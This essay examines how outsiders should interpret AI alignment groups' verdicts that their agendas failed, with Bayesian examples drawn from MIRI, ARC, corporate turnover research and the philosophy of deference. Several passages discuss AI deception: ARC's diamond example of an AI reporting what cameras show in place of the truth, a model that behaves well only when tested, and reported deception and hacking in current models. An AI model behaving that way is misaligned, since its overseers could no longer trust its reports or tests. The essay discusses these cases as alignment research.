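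ARC's best-known problem shows how the rule works. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and its owners want it to tell them whether the diamond is still there. They could train it on questions whose answers they can check. But the AI might learn to give the answer that a person watching the cameras would believe, rather than the true answer. The two answers match in training but differ when a thief tampers with the cameras, and by then the owners are relying on the AI because they can't check for themselves. For ARC, the possibility of this failure is enough reason to look for a better method, even if nobody has shown that training would really go this way.

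The rule lets ARC consider many ideas quickly, because it can reject most methods on paper. ARC admits that it may completely miss methods that would work thanks to the way real machine learning models happen to be structured.

A rejection under such a rule is weak evidence that a method won't work. Suppose that thirty of a hundred methods would work well enough in practice, and that a determined critic can find a plausible failure story for 95% of the dead ends and 80% of the workable ones. An outsider who hears that a method has failed the test should lower their estimate of its chance of working only from 30% to about 27%. Few methods survive, but about 63% of those would work, so passing ARC's test is much stronger evidence than failing it.

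When MIRI complained in 2024 that the field had made little progress, it was also judging that progress against what it thought the problem required. It would have said much the same about a field that was advancing steadily but still far from a solution.

Unlike a group that relies on trained judgement, a group with a strict standard can write down its failure stories. Outsiders can then ask how likely each story is and whether it matters for their purposes. A company that wants to make next year's model somewhat safer may accept a method that ARC would reject, as long as it doesn't expect the method to work forever.

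### Pessimism that rests on evidence

An outsider can also go wrong by updating only on the latest evidence, because a group's low starting belief may come from earlier evidence. Suppose the group in the opening example had once been at 30% too, and ten years of work on related problems had brought it down to 5% before this project began. Those years multiplied the odds against success by about 8, and the project multiplied them by another 5. An outsider who starts at 30% and applies only the factor of 5 ends at 8% and ignores most of what the group has learnt. If the outsider knew nothing of those ten years and trusts the group's reading of them, they should end at 1% as well.

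Some of MIRI's pessimism came from working on the problem. Yudkowsky was optimistic about smarter machines until he looked into it, and MIRI then spent years on alignment without getting very far. But if ten or twenty people with similar assumptions have all failed, outsiders should probably count that as only a few independent attempts. A LessWrong commenter's case against despair is also weak evidence, because it relied on Einstein, Newton and Darwin, who all succeeded, and so can't show how often a field that looks stuck stays stuck.

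Critics have questioned whether MIRI's pessimism responds to evidence at all. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for *Asterisk* magazine, quoted by a commenter under a MIRI fundraising appeal (2025), Clara Collier wrote that the two were "persistently unable to update their priors". In 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about hand-coded programs, and his conclusions stayed the same even though modern neural networks work quite differently.

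A MIRI employee replied that the type of AI had never been central to the argument. The employee argued that any system powerful enough to do what people most want from it would be far easier to build without concern for human flourishing than with it, and that a person can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves. The employee also thought that signs of deception and hacking in current models had confirmed MIRI's predictions.

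The employee's position is coherent, but it means that MIRI's pessimism rests mainly on a general argument, which outsiders can judge for themselves. They shouldn't treat MIRI's continued pessimism as a summary of what the past decade of AI research has shown, because MIRI would probably have stayed pessimistic across a wide range of other results. The examples of deception are separate evidence that outsiders can examine directly.

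A record of forecasts would help outsiders decide how far to trust a group's starting belief. The same employee said that when MIRI's staff privately give a project a percentage chance of working out, they seem about right. If MIRI published those percentages with the results, outsiders could check that claim.

Some theorists argue that two reasonable people shouldn't have different starting beliefs, or at least shouldn't go on disagreeing. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that people with the same prior can't hold different probabilities for a claim once those probabilities are common knowledge. Probabilities are common knowledge when each person knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

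Suppose a group and an outsider both give the group's agenda a 30% chance of success. The group then sees private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 against the agenda and drops to 8%. The outsider sees unrelated evidence with a ratio of 2 in its favour and rises to 46%. If they tell each other their figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Both then multiply the original odds of 7 to 3 against by 5, divide by 2, and arrive at about 15%. Even in these ideal conditions, the outsider doesn't simply adopt the group's figure, because the outsider has evidence the group lacked.

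Aumann's theorem rules out disagreement only between people who share a prior, update by the rules of probability, and know this about each other. Their opinions must also be common knowledge. A verdict meets hardly any of these conditions. MIRI published no probability in 2020, its leaders never heard most outsiders' estimates, and the two sides probably didn't share a prior. People who know the field well still disagree with MIRI after years of public argument, so at least one condition fails, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

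The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that it is harder than it sounds to defend a disagreement as a simple difference in priors. Suppose you give alignment a 30% chance of success and a researcher at MIRI gives it 5%, and you learn that the whole difference comes from inherited temperament. Chance made you the more optimistic one, so your optimism has nothing to do with whether alignment is possible, and you have no reason to trust it over the researcher's pessimism.

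Hanson made this precise by giving each person a deeper set of beliefs, a pre-prior, about how everybody came to have the priors they have. He then required the two to fit together. If p is a person's prior, q is their pre-prior and A is any claim, then

p(A) = q(A | everybody has the priors they actually have)

Someone who meets Hanson's condition must believe that their own prior would have been different only in situations where A was more or less likely. People who agree enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same priors. If their priors differ, each must think their own had a better origin. The ordinary rules of probability don't require anyone to meet this condition, but it is a reasonable demand on somebody who knows why they are optimistic.

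To apply the argument, an outsider needs to know something about where both priors came from. One source may be hiring. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI used to require an extremely close fit in research taste, and people who thought alignment was easy were unlikely to apply, or to get the job if they did. Groups that expect ordinary methods to work presumably also attract people who already agree with them.

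An outsider may decide that their own starting estimate of 30% and the group's 5% both come mostly from temperament and the people each has spent time with. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a new starting estimate of 13%, and the evidence in the opening example then lowers it to about 3%, instead of the 8% the outsider would otherwise have reached. Hanson's argument doesn't imply that the halfway point is right, and it applies equally to optimists' priors. If an equally capable group had started at 60%, averaging all three estimates the same way would give about 24%, and the outsider would end at 6%.

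## New leaders and the wish for a fresh start

A group's beliefs about its agenda can also change because its leadership changes. A new director may close an agenda within months, based on evidence the previous director had known about for years without closing it. Outsiders may then learn more from the verdict about the director than about the research.

New leaders may end an agenda they inherited early, because its failure counts against their predecessor and ending it frees staff and money for their own ideas. A team may also stop early because it wants a fresh start after a bad period, even if nobody has joined or left. The first motive is mostly absent from the cases so far. The same leaders started and abandoned MIRI's 2017 research, and ARIA's new director had worked on its programme from the beginning.

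### Successors and inherited projects

The best evidence on successors comes from companies. *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions* (Weisbach, 1995) followed about 270 large acquisitions from the 1970s and early 1980s. Around a change of chief executive, the buyers became more likely to sell an acquisition at a loss or sell one that the press considered unprofitable.

The pattern held whether the old chief executive retired or resigned. A bad acquisition might explain both a resignation and the sale, but most retirements have little to do with any one purchase, so the change of chief executive probably made a difference by itself.

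Weisbach's result could mean that successors want to drop their predecessors' projects, or that predecessors couldn't admit their mistakes. The acquisitions sold tended to be bad ones, which favours the second explanation, since a successor who merely wanted to clear out old projects would have sold good ones just as readily. But these acquisitions may look worse than they were, because a new chief executive in a hurry may accept a low price and reporters may repeat the new chief's opinion of the old one's deals.

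Write-downs show the successor's personal gain more directly. A write-down lowers the value of an asset in a company's accounts without using any cash. A new executive can take a large one, blame the predecessor, and report better profits the next year. *Asset Writedowns* (Strong and Meyer, 1987) found that a change in senior management was the most important factor in the decision to take a write-down, particularly if the new chief executive came from outside. *Earnings Management and Nonroutine Executive Changes* (Pourciau, 1993) found that incoming executives made accounting choices that lowered profits in the year they arrived and raised them in the next. Some of that rebound is automatic, because an asset with a lower recorded value has less depreciation to deduct from later profits.

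Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) were more sceptical in *Financial Performance Surrounding CEO Turnover*. They attributed most of the changes in research spending, advertising, capital spending and accounting adjustments around a turnover to poor performance. If executives manipulated the figures at all, they seemed to do so only where the company had already been doing badly.

A small research group has no share price, and its director's pay rarely depends on next year's results. The closest equivalent to a new chief executive's write-down is to declare the old agenda a failure, so that modest progress on a new one looks good by comparison. This is harder in a group of ten people who all remember what happened, and the new director has often worked on the old agenda and shares the blame. The effect is therefore probably weaker than in companies, and strongest where a board or funder brings in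 an outsider after several bad years, which is unfortunately also where the agenda is most likely to deserve closing.

### Clean breaks without a new leader

In *The Fresh Start Effect*, Dai, Milkman and Riis (2014) found that people pursue personal goals more at the start of a new period. Google searches for the word "diet" rose by 82% at the start of a new year. Visits by about 12,000 members of a university gym rose by 33% at the start of a week and 47% at the start of a semester. New pledges on stickK, a website where people commit themselves to personal goals, rose by 63% at the start of a week and 145% at the start of a year. The researchers suggested that such dates let people assign their failings to a past period and feel that they are starting again.

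Students also have more free time at the start of a semester, and gyms advertise in January, so some of these increases don't need a psychological explanation. More importantly, the people in these data were taking up goals that most of them probably already had, not abandoning years of work.

A later study of baseball players is a little closer. When a player in the American major leagues moved to the other league in mid-season, his statistics restarted from zero, but when he moved within the same league, they carried over. In *A Double-Edged Sword*, Dai (2018) found that a reset helped players who had been doing badly and hurt those who had been doing well. If research teams are similar, a clean break will appeal most to a team with poor recent results, and may improve its work. But the break would help whether the old agenda was a dead end or merely unlucky.

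MIRI usually publishes its strategy updates around the end of the year, so the December date of its 2020 verdict is little evidence that a wish for a fresh start influenced it. Many of its researchers had moved to the countryside before then, which might have encouraged such a wish, but none of this research can show how much the move contributed. The wish for a clean break probably affects the timing of most verdicts more than their content. If a group would have given up by the summer anyway, outsiders lose little when it does so in January.

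### When the dominant figure has gone

A new leader may also see the evidence more clearly, because they haven't spent years on the old agenda and have no early optimism about it to defend. They may be free to say things that colleagues wouldn't say in front of the founder.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found something similar in whole fields of science. They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with the fields of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more on average. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The researchers concluded that outsiders had been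 reluctant to challenge the eminent scientist.

A star scientist's early death has almost nothing to do with whether their ideas were right, so a field can change course afterward without new evidence against its old direction. This is a reason to give less weight to a change of direction after a founder leaves. But the newcomers' highly cited papers suggest that their ideas were often good and had lacked an opportunity.

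For a group of five or ten people, the loss of collaborators' output is probably the more relevant finding. A group may stop because nobody else could do the founder's part, and outsiders could easily think the idea had failed. The newcomers in these fields also differed from a successor, because they took over no staff or budget and had no existing work to shut down.

### Telling the two readings apart

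The running example shows how much is at stake. Suppose a new director has a 50% chance of closing any inherited agenda regardless of merit. By the earlier formula for such exits, the group stops on 75% of dead ends and 55% of workable agendas, and

P(works | stopped) = (0.30 × 0.55) / (0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.75) = 0.165 / 0.69 ≈ 0.24

The outsider's estimate falls from 30% to only 24%, compared with 8% in the original example.

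A clear-sighted newcomer's verdict deserves far more weight. Suppose the previous director was reluctant to stop and gave up on only 25% of dead ends and 2% of workable agendas. An outsider who saw that director continue an agenda would put the chance that it was workable at 36%. The successor applies the normal standard, which would have stopped 50% of dead ends and 10% of workable agendas. Out of a hundred agendas the previous director reviewed, the successor closes 17 or 18 dead ends and two or three workable agendas that the director had kept. An outsider who knows this and sees the successor close an agenda should lower the estimate from 36% to about 12%. If the successor had closed agendas at random, the estimate should stay at 36%.

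Outsiders can judge the closure partly by its timing. A director who announces it in the first few weeks has probably not had time to review the work, unless they already knew it well. A closure soon after a disappointing result is better evidence that the agenda failed than one that coincides with a new office or funding round. It also matters whether the director closed every project they inherited or only some, and whether the freed money went to their own former specialty.

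Outsiders can also look at the evidence the new director cites. The director may reasonably cite nothing new, because the argument for a fresh assessment is that the old results were already bad enough. But the director should be able to name those results and the standard they failed to meet. Outsiders should be suspicious if the director's own favourite project would fail the same standard.

The people who stayed may be the most useful witnesses, although employees have reasons to agree with a new boss. In the 50% example, about sixty-nine of a hundred agendas stop. The evidence would have stopped thirty-eight of these, and the other thirty-one stop only because the director wanted them gone. Suppose the remaining staff support the closure in 80% of the cases where the evidence was sufficient and 40% of the others. If they support it, the outsider's estimate should be about 18%. If they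 object, it should be about 33%, slightly above where it started, because most of the agendas stopped over staff objections had survived an honest assessment.

Outsiders should give more weight to dissent from people who still work for the director than to their agreement, because disagreeing with their boss is risky. Staff who object may be defending work they have already invested in, and those who have left may hold grudges.

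### ARC's departing critic

The Alignment Research Center is an example of the opposite. One of its researchers lost faith and left, but the group continued with a changed agenda, and its founder returned to lead it.

The researcher, David Matolcsi, worked on ARC's theoretical agenda from October 2023 to January 2025. When he published his account of its obstacles, he was working at the European AI Office, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He had volunteered to explain the agenda publicly while he was still at ARC, and the group supported him even though much of what he wrote was negative. His three posts give his own judgement, not the group's, but ARC linked to them from its website and recommended them to readers who wanted to understand the objections.

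ARC hoped to build a mathematical explanation of a neural network's behaviour as the network trained. No human could read the explanation, but a computer could use it to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, or to notice when the network had produced a good result for the wrong reason.

Matolcsi worried most that some things have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data, and ARC would have to accept that as a brute fact. But if ARC also accepted as a brute fact that the model behaves nicely whenever people test it, the explanation would be useless for catching a deceptive model. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could tell which facts it could safely leave unexplained. He also feared that the search for explanations would waste computing power on the wrong things. A model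 might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing about gravity, and the search might rediscover Newton's theory before checking for deception.

He reported that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious version of the agenda a 10–20% chance of success, while he put it at about zero. He admitted that this might sound overconfident, but said that if he allowed himself anything higher, he would have to work at ARC, given the stakes.

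Given that remark, his colleagues' decision to stay reveals little about how likely they think success is, because under Guedj and Scharfstein's rule even a tiny chance is enough to carry on when someone thinks success could help prevent a catastrophe. His departure suggests that his own estimate is very low, but it is still one person's estimate. Matolcsi said he had never fully understood the thinking of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the most complete vision of the agenda, and that there might be solutions he had failed to grasp.

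Someone at ARC replied that, in their personal view, the agenda's best justification was a more limited goal, a formal theory of explanations good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Matolcsi answered that even this would require solving the problem of brute facts. After discussing it with others, the person at ARC agreed that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem. They still thought it would be easier to solve once ARC had a working theory of explanation, but now wanted some work on both at once. This public concession by an insider is good evidence that the objection was serious.

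### A reformulated agenda

ARC then changed how it stated its goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the motive that finding rare catastrophes by trying random inputs would take an extremely long time. The new goal is the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any type of network, some method that uses the network's internal structure can estimate its average behaviour at least as well as trying it on random inputs. The principle initially covers untrained networks with random weights.

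One of ARC's researchers illustrates the difference with whole numbers. To estimate what share of the numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors, you could check a thousand at random and assume that the rest look the same. ARC's kind of method would start with a reasoned guess of half, correct it for the thousand numbers checked, and keep the original guess for all the others. This avoids assuming that unchecked cases resemble the checked ones, an assumption that a deceptive model would exploit.

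The reformulation led to an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Someone who first interned at ARC in 2022 wrote on its site that they had never seen conceptual and theoretical progress as fast as in 2025. ARC has also set up a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms, so outsiders can check part of the work themselves.

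But a new formulation can also be a fresh start that lets a group disregard old problems. The best check is to go back to Matolcsi's objections. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC answered them on the forum where Matolcsi had posted them. He wrote that the group no longer accepts brute facts about a computation, such as how much a queen is worth in chess, and expects to explain everything that happens inside a well-defined system. Only facts about the outside world can remain unexplained, and ARC prefers simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. He also thought ARC no longer had to decide which parts of a network deserved explaining, because it now seeks one explanation of everything the network has learnt.

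These answers are clearer than ARC's earlier ones, but they are plans, and the researcher admitted that they make the agenda look much more ambitious. In ARC's own account, also one researcher's personal view, the group had spent very little time on real-world data and did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find the structure in a trained network. The researcher said continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". Detecting good results that came about for the wrong reasons was mostly "on the back burner", and the researcher couldn't say how it would work. ARC's successes so far are therefore in the part of the agenda furthest from Matolcsi's worries. After seeing the new answers, Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge them. His estimate of about zero applies to the agenda of early 2025, and he has not published a new one.

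### What a founder's return is worth

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and later became technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute, announced in the summer of 2026 that he had returned to ARC as executive director. He called its agenda "an ambitious bet" and the most promising single backup plan if current alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He put the chance of such a breakdown at 20–30%.

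ARC is betting that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding those explanations is not much harder than training the networks. Christiano thinks the first claim is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

That is at the bottom of the range that Matolcsi said his colleagues gave in the past, although Christiano's figure includes a deadline and theirs may not have. The founder's enthusiastic return shows that he is more committed, which gives outsiders little reason to raise their estimates. He took the job because he thought even a small chance of success would be valuable. He estimated that the next few years of ARC's work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.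 Christiano gave up other attractive options to do this, which is good evidence that he is sincere but only weak evidence that he is right.

He also didn't return with a newcomer's detachment, since the agenda was largely his and ARC had listed him among the contributors to recent results before he came back. Anyone who leads ARC will believe in the agenda, and people who leave will tend not to. Suppose a founder would return 40% of the time if the agenda was workable and 30% of the time if it was a dead end. An outsider who had given the agenda a 30% chance of being workable should then raise that to about 36%.

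Christiano's return does change how well ARC can carry out the work. If Matolcsi, after more than a year there, couldn't describe the agenda in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, much of it was probably in their heads. ARC lists only five full-time researchers, including Christiano. A group that small is likely to be stronger with its founder, so a failure under him would be stronger evidence against the idea than a failure without him.

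MIRI's leaders saw the shortage of time as a reason to give up a slow project, but Christiano drew a different conclusion. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave an even more urgent forecast than theirs, with perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows. Yet he had chosen to lead a theoretical project. He expects that if current methods fail, people will have months or years of chaos in which to find something better, and that ideas worked out beforehand will then be especially valuable. Outsiders can conclude that urgency alone doesn't settle whether an agenda is worth pursuing, since one group abandoned research because time was short and another took it up for the same reason.

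Christiano has made it easier to learn from ARC's coming results. He thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability it will find out within six to twelve months. A reply on ARC's behalf named a possible milestone, which is to fully explain AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. It also said that ARC was prepared to give up on any method that didn't scale as well as training does.

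Suppose an outsider accepts his 10% estimate that the agenda is workable, and thinks ARC would announce failure within a year on 40% of dead ends and 2% of workable agendas. An announcement should lower the outsider's estimate to below 1%, while a year of continued work should raise it to about 15%. The rise should be smaller if they think a founder would be slow to admit defeat. They should also check that the work really has continued. In September 2026, Christiano announced another demanding role in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), and he had promised ARC his main attention only for the next six months. If he steps back because other work seems more urgent, outsiders should barely change their estimate of the agenda.

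## When to defer, in belief and in action

After allowing for reluctance, money, pessimism and new leaders, an outsider knows roughly how strong a group's verdict is as evidence. They still have to choose whether to weigh it against their own evidence or adopt the group's judgement in place of their own. Philosophers disagree about which is right, and the choice matters most when the group knows more than the outsider but errs in a known direction.

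Suppose a group has worked on an agenda for three years and now gives it a 5% chance of working, while an outsider who has read little about it would have said 30%. Over years of published forecasts, about 15% of the projects the group rated at 5% went on to work. The group is therefore better informed than the outsider, but too pessimistic.

### Letting the group's judgement replace your own

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the strongest kind of deference, which she adapted from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, illustrates it with a red traffic light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops, and although they know they are in a hurry, they don't count that as a reason to keep going. Zagzebski thinks belief can work the same way. If somebody judges, as carefully as they can, that they would get nearer the truth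 by believing what an authority believes than by working it out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons, a replacement she calls preemption.

Raz's main argument concerns track records. Suppose an outsider answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a group answers 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 44 questions, and the group will be right on 32 of those. An outsider who always follows the group gets 80 right. If they overrule it on a quarter of the disagreements, without any special reason for picking those, they lose eight correct answers and gain three, ending up with 75.

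Zagzebski also cites experiments with a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to predict green every time and are right 75% of the time. People predict green on only about 75% of the flashes, so they are right about 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that the argument supports following the group but gives no reason to set one's own evidence aside. An outsider who weighed all the evidence and found that the group's opinion always outweighed the rest would also score 80. They could do better by overruling the group only when they had strong evidence against it. If they did so on five questions and were right on four, they would score 83. They could identify those five questions only by considering their own evidence.

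Lackey also objects that preemption leaves people defenceless against absurd claims. Zagzebski answers that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. In Lackey's view, a patient who notices that the prescription is absurd has already weighed it against the other things they know.

In the example, an outsider who applied preemption literally would adopt the group's 5%, although the group's record points to 15%. Zagzebski can avoid this result because she allows a thermometer or even a strategy to be an authority, as Baril notes in a review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority*. The outsider could therefore defer to a rule that turns this group's 5% into 15%. That gives the right answer, but someone had to weigh the group's record to write the rule.

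*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption also causes trouble when the outsider and the group already lean the same way. Suppose both initially gave the agenda a 30% chance of success. The outsider's evidence lowers their estimate to 18%, and unrelated evidence lowers the group's to 8%. Together, the two bodies of evidence justify an estimate of about 4%. An outsider who deferred by discarding their own evidence would stop at 8%, which is too optimistic.

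Other philosophers have tried to keep part of the idea. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts that an authority's word preempts other reasons, but denies that an argument designed for politics can explain why. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower thesis, that people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. Cases in which the size of the authority's bias has been measured seem to be good candidates.

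The best reason for taking preemption seriously is that outsiders have biases too. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa, who points out that people worried about their own biased judgement can't rely on further thought to correct it, because the same bias will shape that thought. A researcher who loves an agenda will find reasons why a verdict against it doesn't apply to their case. They might do better to decide in advance how far a verdict would move them, and then stick to that decision.

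### Treating the verdict as one reason among others

Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisors, whose opinions are evidence to weigh along with everything else. Jurors do this when the prosecution and the defence each call an expert. In the example, the outsider would use the group's record to correct its 5% estimate to 15%, then adjust for anything they know that the group doesn't.

An advisor should also be able to answer questions about the advice. Lackey imagines an oncologist who was away when a patient's scans arrived, and whose competent colleague told her only that the diagnosis was pancreatic cancer. The oncologist may know that this is true, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply assert it to the patient as his doctor, because she can't explain or defend it. A grant officer who has read only the announcement is in the same position when telling applicants that an agenda has failed.

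Lackey suggests that people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still see who explains the subject better and listens more carefully. These signs are a weaker guide than she implies, because someone can explain a subject well and still be wrong, and a group whose judgement comes from years of practice may be right without being able to say why.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, asks how people should weigh an opinion against the evidence behind it. He imagines a mathematician who shows a genuine proof to an equally able colleague, who isn't convinced. On Kelly's total evidence view, the mathematician should become a little less confident, since anyone can make a mistake, but the proof is still very strong evidence and the colleague's doubt doesn't cancel it. He doesn't think there is a general rule for how much the opinions and the evidence behind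 them should each count, because either can greatly outweigh the other, depending on the case.

Kelly's view suits a group with a known bias, because the bias affects the group's reading of its results more than the results themselves. An outsider who can see the results should rely mainly on them and less on the group's opinion. After Redwood published its data, readers could judge for themselves how weak its first attempt had been. When the results are secret, as MIRI's were, the outsider has little else besides the group's opinion and has to correct it for bias as well as they can. But Kelly's view gives little practical help to a funder who has an afternoon to decide.

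Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the clearest method for handling a known bias. His "expert" is someone whose probability you adopt as your own, much the same as Hall's database expert. He thinks such people hardly exist. He would believe a weather forecaster who was confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad.

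For the ordinary case of partial trust, Elga recommends going back to what you would have thought before the disagreement, given its circumstances. If you know that a friend can't think straight in hot weather, her general record is the wrong guide on a hot day. If you would have said beforehand that she would be the mistaken one in 80% of the disagreements that arise in the heat, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken now. For a verdict, the quantity to estimate is

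P(works | the group says 5%, and what is known about how it came to say so)

The group's forecasting record implies a 15% chance that the agenda could still succeed. That estimate should be higher if the group reached its own figure in the month after its founder left and usually becomes gloomy when people leave. It should be lower if the group gave up an agenda it had strong reasons to defend.

Elga also shows how outsiders can go wrong by trusting themselves. Suppose an outsider reads twenty verdicts against agendas they like, and each time decides there is a 70% chance that they are right and the group is wrong. By the end they will be sure that groups give up too early and that they are the better judge, without having learnt how any of the agendas would have turned out.

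He does allow people to discount an opponent who, in their view, has got the neighbouring questions wrong. In his example, Ann doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, because she thinks Beth is wrong about souls and rights as well. MIRI and its more optimistic critics are in a similar position, since they disagree about when AGI will arrive, how hard alignment is and what to conclude from current models. Each side can reasonably discount what the other says about a particular agenda, but if they always do, neither will learn anything from the other. A verdict that contradicts a group's earlier hopes, as MIRI's did in 2020, is harder to discount in this way.

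### Four conditions for deferring

Deferring to a group's verdict is sound when the group has evidence the outsider lacks, its likely biases push against the verdict or the outsider can correct for them, the verdict covers the outsider's version of the approach, and the outsider has no strong evidence of their own. None of these conditions is enough by itself.

A group can have a lot of private evidence and not use it. If a new director closes an agenda without reading its ten years of unpublished results, the verdict reflects none of that evidence.

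When a founder gives up an agenda she loves, her verdict is credible because all her biases favor keeping it. But she may have changed her mind only because she finally took her own published papers seriously. In that case, an outsider who read those papers years ago learns nothing new from her verdict.

MIRI's 2024 strategy update meets the coverage condition as well as any statement could, because nobody working on alignment could say their approach was outside its scope. But, as discussed earlier, it contained little news about any one agenda.

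A verdict is more useful to people who have no evidence of their own, but only if it is informative. Somebody new to the field had no evidence to weigh against Conjecture's admission of failure in 2022, but it should still have barely changed their views, because almost any alignment group could have said the same.

When all four conditions hold, the outsider can adopt the group's estimate, corrected for bias, without investigating further. For example, someone might be about to try a method when a well-funded group drops that exact method after a series of unpublished failures. Usually one of the conditions holds only in part, and then the outsider should move only part of the way toward the group's estimate.

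### The argument about deference among alignment researchers

In *The problem of graceful deference*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, the alignment researcher Tsvi (2025) described the role of deference in his own career. If anyone had asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he wrote, he would have given a long argument about agents and their values. He now wished he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, it seemed interesting, and he knew some mathematics. The long argument was also true, but it obscured how he had come to choose the work.

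He thought that many people had deferred to Yudkowsky in this way, and that as a result the field had put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. He calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, so he attributes the problem to too many people making the same mistake at once, rather than to a poor choice of authority.

Wei Dai, who had argued against some of Yudkowsky's strategic choices at the time, disagreed with that description and thought the mistakes had been obvious even then. He conceded that nobody can become an expert on everything, but said that people who were going to spend their careers on AI safety could have become experts on its basic strategic questions first. He also thought that Yudkowsky explained the background to a problem well, but that people had trusted his choice of direction too much.

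Tsvi answered that each of those questions could take up a career, and that he couldn't have settled them when he was starting out. He agreed that deferring to Yudkowsky had been bad, and said he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. The two misunderstood each other for much of the exchange, but they also disagreed about how much a serious newcomer should check before following somebody. Dai's standard is reasonable for a question that will decide several years of work, but it would be too demanding for a funder who hears about dozens of agendas a year.

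Their argument also applies to verdicts of failure. Many people who now read MIRI's statements first learnt about alignment from MIRI. Lackey argues against Zagzebski that members of an insular group will find that their leaders' teachings survive careful reflection, because those teachings shaped how they reflect. Someone who took up agent foundations because of Yudkowsky, and drops it because of him, has deferred to him both times and may never have judged the work.

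Tsvi's main remedy is for people to say when they are deferring and to whom. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), he suggests that anyone who updates on other people's opinions should also share the probability they held before. An outsider could say, "I gave this agenda a 30% chance of working, and 8% after the group gave up, but I haven't seen its results." Anybody who hears this knows that the drop to 8% came from the group's verdict and won't count it as separate evidence. He also recommends saying what would make you stop trusting the person you are following. For a group's verdict on its own agenda, that might be learning that the group was about to run out of money.

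*Dangers of deference* (2022) points out that people who adopt someone else's opinion don't get the details that produced it, so they can't tell how new evidence should change it. If someone later showed that MIRI's software had been at fault, Soares would know how to revise his view, but a reader who remembered only that the research had failed would not. People also infer beliefs wrongly from behaviour. An outsider who sees a group move its staff to other work may conclude that the group thinks the old work is hopeless, when it may just have found something better for them to do.

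One commenter objected that borrowing beliefs saves a lot of effort and probably makes people more accurate, as long as they borrow from mainstream thinkers and not contrarians. That is sensible advice in most subjects, but alignment research has no settled mainstream, and MIRI would count as contrarian by most definitions.

### Why a lower chance can make the work worth more

An outsider can fully believe a verdict and still have good reason to work on the agenda, because the value of joining also depends on how many other people are working on it.

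Suppose research has logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount of progress. If p is the chance that the approach is sound, V is the value of success and n is the number of researchers, then

Value of the work = p × V × ln(n)

Value of one more researcher ≈ p × V / n

Before the verdict, an agenda has a 30% chance of success and 20 researchers, so one more researcher is worth 0.30 / 20 = 0.015 of V. The verdict cuts the chance to 8%, and only four researchers stay, so one more is now worth 0.08 / 4 = 0.02 of V, about 1.3 times as much as before. The formula assumes a very small addition to the team, and counting the newcomer as a whole fifth person lowers the ratio to about 1.2.

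The result depends heavily on how many people leave.

| Outsider's estimate after the verdict | 4 researchers remain | 10 remain | All 20 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 8% | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 17% | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

At 8%, adding a researcher is worth more than it was before the verdict only if five or fewer people remain. So an outsider who wants to use this argument needs to count the remaining researchers, which takes some effort when people leave without announcing it.

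The argument can fail if the group that left took its skills and tools with it. The gain disappears if a newcomer would get less than about three-quarters as much done as before, because nobody maintains the code or remembers why the earlier experiments went wrong. The argument can also fail if an agenda needs a minimum number of people. If an approach takes ten researchers just to train the models and keep the software running, a fifth researcher may achieve nothing, whatever the formula gives.

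It may also be wrong to count only the people still working on the agenda. If 20 people worked on it for five years, their 100 person-years of work remain after they leave. If the value of the next year's work depends on that total, the verdict cuts that value to about a quarter, because the agenda's chance of success has fallen and the total hasn't. Counting total work is better when the group published what it learnt. When the group kept its results secret, newcomers inherit little of the earlier work, so counting people is more accurate, but the newcomers may then spend years repeating the same failures.

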